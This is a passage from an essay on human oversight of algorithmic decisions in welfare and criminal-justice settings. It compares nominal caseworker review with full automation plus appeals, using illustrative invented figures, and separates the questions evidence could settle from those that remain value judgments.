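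Criminal punishment is a harder case for defenders of algorithms. In *Beyond “Fairness”*, Sabera argues that basing punishment on predictions violates a person's right to be treated as an individual, even if the predictions are accurate and fair. The argument relies on the principle that nobody should be punished more than they deserve. Someone who thinks sentences should mainly prevent crime will reject that principle, and better data about reoffending cannot settle the disagreement.

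### Whose interests does the overseer serve?

Crootof and colleagues object to what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they compare the two and add a person to make up for the machine's weaknesses, but overlook the new weaknesses that the combination creates, such as automation bias. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether people or algorithms should make a given decision.

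They want lawmakers to state what the person is for, because different roles call for different rules:

| Role | What the law would have to ensure |
|---|---|
| Taking over when the system fails | Staff regularly practise deciding without it |
| Justifying the decision | The person knows the actual reasons and can explain them |
| Slowing the system down | The delay is long enough to prevent harm |
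| Protecting jobs | A person remains employed, whether or not decisions improve |

The last role may benefit the employee at the claimant's expense. Legislators may also keep the purpose of oversight vague because they disagree about it. If they define it narrowly, an agency could use the definition to neglect everything else. A statute can prevent such neglect by naming several roles and specifying who performs each. If it names none, nobody can tell whether the overseer has succeeded.

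One role of human overseers is to make decisions legitimate in the eyes of the people they affect. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked people to judge hypothetical decisions about policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants rated decisions as fairest when a machine made a prediction and a person was heavily involved, and as least fair when the machine decided alone. But in research that Crootof and colleagues cite, perceived legitimacy depended much more on whether the data had been gathered for that decision or compiled by a third party than on whether a human or an AI decided.

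An agency could exploit such attitudes by hiring people to sign decisions they do not influence. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, suggests a better reason for wanting a human, which is that people want decisions that someone can discuss with them and justify. That requires an official who listens and can change her mind. It also requires some consistency, since the outcome should not depend on which reviewer a person gets.

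Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the system. Ji asks whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. A jobseeker might learn that a training certificate would move him into a better category, but still have no way to object that the categories reward quick employment over a career he wants.

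Ji is mainly concerned with choices that shape a whole life, so the argument applies more naturally to careers than to a one-off payment. A caseworker also cannot renegotiate employment policy with every jobseeker. But jobseekers could help choose the system's goals before an agency adopts it, which is a good reason for Green's public approval to involve more than a vote by officials.

### When the software is better than the reviewer

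As software improves, individual review becomes harder to justify as a way to reduce errors, because even a few wrong overrides can outweigh the corrections. Very few offices know whether their staff are reliable enough for review to reduce errors.

The agency must also be sure that the software predicts who is eligible, not just which claims staff refuse. An overall error rate of 1 percent could also hide a rate of 30 percent among people who have just moved to a refuge.

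If the software passes those tests, full automation with a strong right of appeal could be fairer than nominal review. Suppose the software refuses 200 claims, 40 of them wrongly. A caseworker who spends three minutes on each refusal takes ten hours and mostly approves the software's decisions. In the same time, the office could instead hear up to 60 appeals at ten minutes each. In the invented figures below, a quarter of the people rightly refused also appeal, and the appeals officer grants 80 percent of the deserving appeals and 10 percent of the others.

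| Arrangement | Wrongful refusals corrected | Claims wrongly paid | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal review of every refusal | 2 | 1 | 39 |
| Appeals, if half of those wrongly refused appeal | 16 | 4 | 28 |
| Appeals, if a tenth of those wrongly refused appeal | 3 | 4 | 41 |

Appeals do better only if the people who received wrong decisions use them. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal against grades that their children deserved. If reviewers mistakenly raise those grades, appeals add errors and favour the rich. Other people may never appeal because nobody notified them properly, as happened in Michigan.

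The essay's answer is to use appeals to improve the whole system. If one claimant proves that a database is out of date, the office can reopen every refusal that relied on it, even for people who never complained. It could also keep paying existing recipients until it has heard their appeals, and check a random sample of refusals that nobody challenged.

Automating a decision openly also has a legal advantage, because the claimant then clearly has the data protection rights that a caseworker's signature can put in doubt.

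Automation can also make decisions faster, and someone who would wait months for an official may reasonably prefer a computer's answer today. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, describes access to justice worldwide as dire. Some legal scholars would go further and require automation in certain high-stakes settings where it outperforms people. But an appeal needs a person with time to hear it, so automation cannot fully solve a shortage of officials.

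The case for automation is strongest when the rule is clear, the facts are reliable and a mistake is easy to reverse. It is much weaker for deciding whether to remove a child from their home or whether a claimant had a good excuse. In those cases, software that outperforms a nominal human review may still be worse than a careful human decision.

### What evidence could settle

Some of these disputes would shrink if agencies measured their decisions properly, while others would remain.

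| Question | Evidence could show | People would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Should a caseworker check the software? | Whether she corrects more errors than she makes | Whether the system is acceptable even when accurate |
| Should claimants have a right to a human decision? | Whether people use individual facts better than software does | Whether a person is owed human judgment for its own sake |
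| Should the public approve each system? | Whether approval keeps out harmful systems without losing useful ones | How much control voters should have when they may be wrong |
| Can appeals replace routine review? | Who appeals, who wins and how long it takes | How to divide the remaining errors among claimants |

Two legislators who accept the same trial results could still disagree about whether humans should decide claims. If human decisions caused five more wrongful refusals per 1,000 claims than automated ones, but let every claimant speak to the person deciding, one legislator might think the conversation was worth the extra mistakes and the other might not. A survey could show how many claimants would choose the conversation, but not whether it is fair to provide it when five more people would be wrongly refused.
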